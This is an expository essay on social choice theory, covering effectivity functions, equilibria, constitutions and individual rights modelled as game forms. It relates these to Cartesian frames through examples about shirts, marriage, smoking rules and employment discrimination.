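A strong equilibrium, from which no coalition can profitably move, always produces an outcome in the core. Peleg and Holzman, in *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, state that some game form with a given effectivity function has a strong equilibrium under all preferences if and only if the function is stable and maximal (the counterpart of tightness for any number of players). Stability is automatic with two players, so maximality is enough, but it is hard to check with more players. Boros and Gurvich (1996), in *Stable Effectivity Functions and Perfect Graphs*, describe characterising stable effectivity functions in general as very difficult.

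### Constitutions that always have an equilibrium

Peleg, Peters and Storcken found which constitutions can be represented by a game form that has an equilibrium under all preferences. Peleg and Holzman state the condition for any constitution that meets the requirements of the representation theorem. For each person, we choose a set of outcomes that everyone else together can't keep the result out of. These sets must all have an outcome in common, however we choose them.

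The shirt constitution fails this test. The first person can't prevent a clash and the second can't prevent a match, but no outcome is both. Peleg and Holzman interpret the condition as requiring individual rights to be weak, meaning that they exclude only a few outcomes.

Angelina's case passes. She may marry Edwin, marry the judge or stay single, and any marriage requires the consent of both partners. The two men together can force her to stay single, so they can keep the result out of any set that doesn't contain "single". Angelina and either man can do the same. We can therefore choose only sets that contain "single".

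In one suitable game form, Angelina names one man or nobody, each man accepts or refuses, and she marries the man she names if he accepts. If she names nobody and both men refuse, no one can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium whatever their preferences are.

The equilibrium can also be a bad one. If everyone most wants Angelina to marry Edwin, they are all worse off in it than in another equilibrium, where she names him and he accepts. Hurwicz and Schmeidler call a game form acceptable if it always has an equilibrium and no equilibrium is worse for everybody than some other outcome. Peleg and Holzman show that no acceptable game form can give two people separate powers to exclude something. The kingmaker's game form is acceptable, but no individual in it can exclude anything.

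As a partial remedy, they also report that any constitution that passes the test has a representation in which, for every equilibrium, there is an efficient equilibrium that everyone likes at least as much. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome improves on it for everybody. Angelina and Edwin would still have to coordinate on the efficient one.

### Rights as powers

Gärdenfors's rights are legal powers. Peleg and Peters explain in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (2010) that a group with such a right must be legally entitled to have the final state lie in a given set of states. Peleg's constitution consists of a list of rights, an assignment of those rights to groups, and a function specifying which sets of states a group can attain with its rights. He also counts obligations, such as paying taxes, as rights, so acquiring more rights can reduce what someone can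 attain.

In his office example, the only right is an obligation not to smoke in the presence of a non-smoker. A group made up only of smokers can make the air smoky or clear, but a group that includes a non-smoker can only make it clear.

If the office contains both kinds of worker, no game form can give them all these powers. A smoker could force smoky air and a non-smoker could force clear air, but any two sets that different players can force must overlap. The powers are compatible only if smokers have theirs only when no non-smoker is present. Peleg acknowledges that such conflicts occur, as when a taxi driver may smoke only without passengers, but regards them as marginal and usually assumes they don't arise. To represent the rule in one table, we would have to specify who is in the room in each state.

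Amartya Sen had earlier defined rights in terms of preferences. Suppose two social states differ only in a matter private to one person, such as the colour of that person's shirt. On Sen's account, a right requires that for at least one such pair, whenever the state the person prefers is available, society must not choose the other.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura objected to this in 1992 with the shirt example. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, present the argument using the matching-pennies preferences above. Neither person knows what the other wants, and each chooses the shirt with the better worst outcome, so both wear white. The second person prefers wb to ww, and these outcomes differ only in that person's shirt, so Sen's condition can count ww as a violation of that person's right. But the second person chose freely,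 and nobody interfered. The game form handles this case better, because having the right consists in being able to choose.

### Sen's objection

Sen replied that the difficult question is which strategies a society should allow people. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, quote his warning: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." A game form records who may do what without justifying it, and even a dictatorship has one. Sen thought that justifying those permissions would lead back to social choice.

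Suzumura and Yoshihara accept that this question needs an answer, and propose a procedure in two stages. A society first chooses a game form and then plays it. They illustrate the choice with a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment:

- Under one rule, the smoker decides whether to smoke, and the non-smoker can stay or leave.
- Under the other, the smoker needs the non-smoker's permission.

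Suppose the smoker most wants to smoke alone, and the non-smoker most wants to stay in clean air but would rather leave than sit in smoke. The choice of rule then determines which of them gets their way. Under the first rule, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. Under the second, nobody smokes and both stay.

Preferences are therefore needed again when people choose the rules. Suzumura and Yoshihara let people rank combinations of a rule and its outcome, and show that Arrow's problem can arise here too. If people judge rules only by the outcomes they like and the power they get, any procedure that meets versions of Arrow's other conditions makes one person's judgement decisive. A democratic procedure becomes possible if everyone, except perhaps one person, rejects any rule that leaves them with no power, whatever its outcome. The game forms this procedure selects give everyone some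 power and always have an efficient equilibrium.

This answers Sen's objection only in part. The procedure shows how a society could decide which rights to grant, but its success depends on people already valuing their own rights for more than the results, and Sen is right that the game form alone can't supply those values.

### What a frame leaves out of a right

A frame has rows for what the agent can do, but doesn't mark which of them are legal. Peleg considers only legal game forms, which omit strategies that break the law. We could do the same to a frame by deleting rows, which Garrabrant calls committing. But the smaller frame would look the same whether the agent was obeying a law, keeping a promise or physically unable to do anything else.

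Pattanaik and Xu keep the illegal strategies and label them. In one of their examples, a worker chooses a religion and an employer then decides whether to fire the worker. Write H or M for a Hindu or Muslim worker, followed by f if the employer fires the worker and k if the employer keeps the worker:

| | worker is Hindu | worker is Muslim | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **always fire** | Hf | Mf | yes |
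| **never fire** | Hk | Mk | yes |
| **fire only a Hindu** | Hf | Mk | no |
| **fire only a Muslim** | Hk | Mf | no |

An employer can legally fire someone, but can't make the firing depend on religion. This distinction applies to whole policies, so a Cartesian frame suits it well because each row can be a whole policy.

The first two columns have the same pattern as the table of the umbrella agent that sees the weather. If we delete the two rows that the law against discrimination forbids, the pattern becomes that of the agent that can't see the weather. The law therefore stops the employer from observing the worker's religion in Garrabrant's sense, because the employer can't respond to it, although the employer may still know what the worker believes.

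The deleted rows matter when someone breaks the law. If the employer fires a Hindu worker, the world is Hf, which could have come from the legal strategy "always fire" or the illegal strategy "fire only a Hindu". A court would need to know what the employer would have done with a Muslim worker. Pattanaik and Xu point out that finding this out is a way of inferring the employer's motive, so motives remain part of the reasoning even though they aren't in the table.

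Preferences can matter too. In another of Pattanaik and Xu's examples, a new law allows a woman to go out unescorted, but her husband intends to punish her if she does, and she stays at home. They think he has actually violated her right if she would have gone out without the threat, but doubt that he has if she would have stayed at home anyway. The options, strategies and outcome are the same in both cases, so you can't tell them apart from a table that leaves out her preferences.

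A frame also doesn't identify who holds a right or who owes the corresponding duty. It has one agent and one environment, and the environment may combine an employer, a court and the weather. We can draw a separate frame for each person, but connecting the frames requires a list of people, which a game form already includes.

### Adding utilities to a frame

Adding utilities to a frame is one way to coarsen its worlds. We replace each entry a·e with its utility, u(a·e), or with a pair of utilities if both sides have them.

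Suppose the umbrella agent can't see the weather. It values going without an umbrella in the sun at 3, having one in any weather at 2, and getting wet at 0:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **take it** | 2 | 2 |
| **leave it** | 0 | 3 |

The original table had four different worlds, but this one repeats the number 2. The tie comes from the agent's preferences, not the rules.

If we treat the numbers as worlds, the tie changes the apparent structure of the game. The original table isn't tight, but the new one is, because any set that contains 2, or both 0 and 3, contains a whole row, and the complement of any other set contains a whole column. The new table is also rectangular, since 2 fills the top row and the other numbers appear once, so by Gurvich's theorem it comes from a tree with perfect information. In that tree, the agent moves first, and the weather moves only if the agent leaves the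 umbrella at home. The weather appears to respond to the agent's decision, although in the original table neither side could respond to the other.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger avoid coincidental ties between payoffs by using complete plays instead. We can also test whether a tie is coincidental by slightly changing the utility of one world at a time. For example, if the utility of having an umbrella in the sun is changed to 2.1, the two entries in the top row are no longer equal. If a tie remains under every such change, the same world must appear in both cells.

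The test works only if we change the utilities of worlds. Changing each cell of the table separately would also break the ties that come from the rules. It is therefore safer to work out what an agent can observe, or who moves first, before adding utilities.

### Stopping at options

Leaving preferences out makes results about frames more general. If an agent can ensure that it has an umbrella, it can do so whether or not it wants one. We can compare agents whose aims differ or are unknown, and we don't have to assign preferences to the weather. Effectivity functions have the same advantage. Theorists who study stability lose only part of this generality, because their results have to hold under all preferences.

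Without preferences, we can't predict what people will do. The two shirt games have the same frame, but one has no equilibrium and the other leads to a result that both players dislike. Nor can we tell from a frame whether a person who could carry out a threat is likely to do so. Garrabrant accepts this limitation in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* and suggests that utilities and facts about behaviour could be added later.

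Adding utilities still wouldn't determine what the umbrella agent should do, because a frame also lacks probabilities. The table is the same whether the chance of rain is 1% or 99%. If that chance is p, taking the umbrella is worth 2 and leaving it is worth 3(1 − p) on average, so the agent should take it if p is greater than 1/3.

Probabilities would also resolve matching pennies. If each person cares only about whether the shirts match, there is an equilibrium in which both toss a coin to choose a shirt. A frame could include this if its options were ways of randomising and its "worlds" were lotteries over the four outcomes. The definition allows this because W can be any set.

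Social choice theorists have done something similar. Peleg and Holzman report a theorem of Peleg and Zamir that covers any constitution meeting the conditions of the representation theorem, including the shirt constitution. Given the players' utilities and their beliefs about one another, there is a rule, which may choose the outcome by lottery, that gives everyone the powers the constitution assigns them and has an equilibrium. But a designer who relies on this theorem has to know those utilities and beliefs, which game forms were meant to do without.
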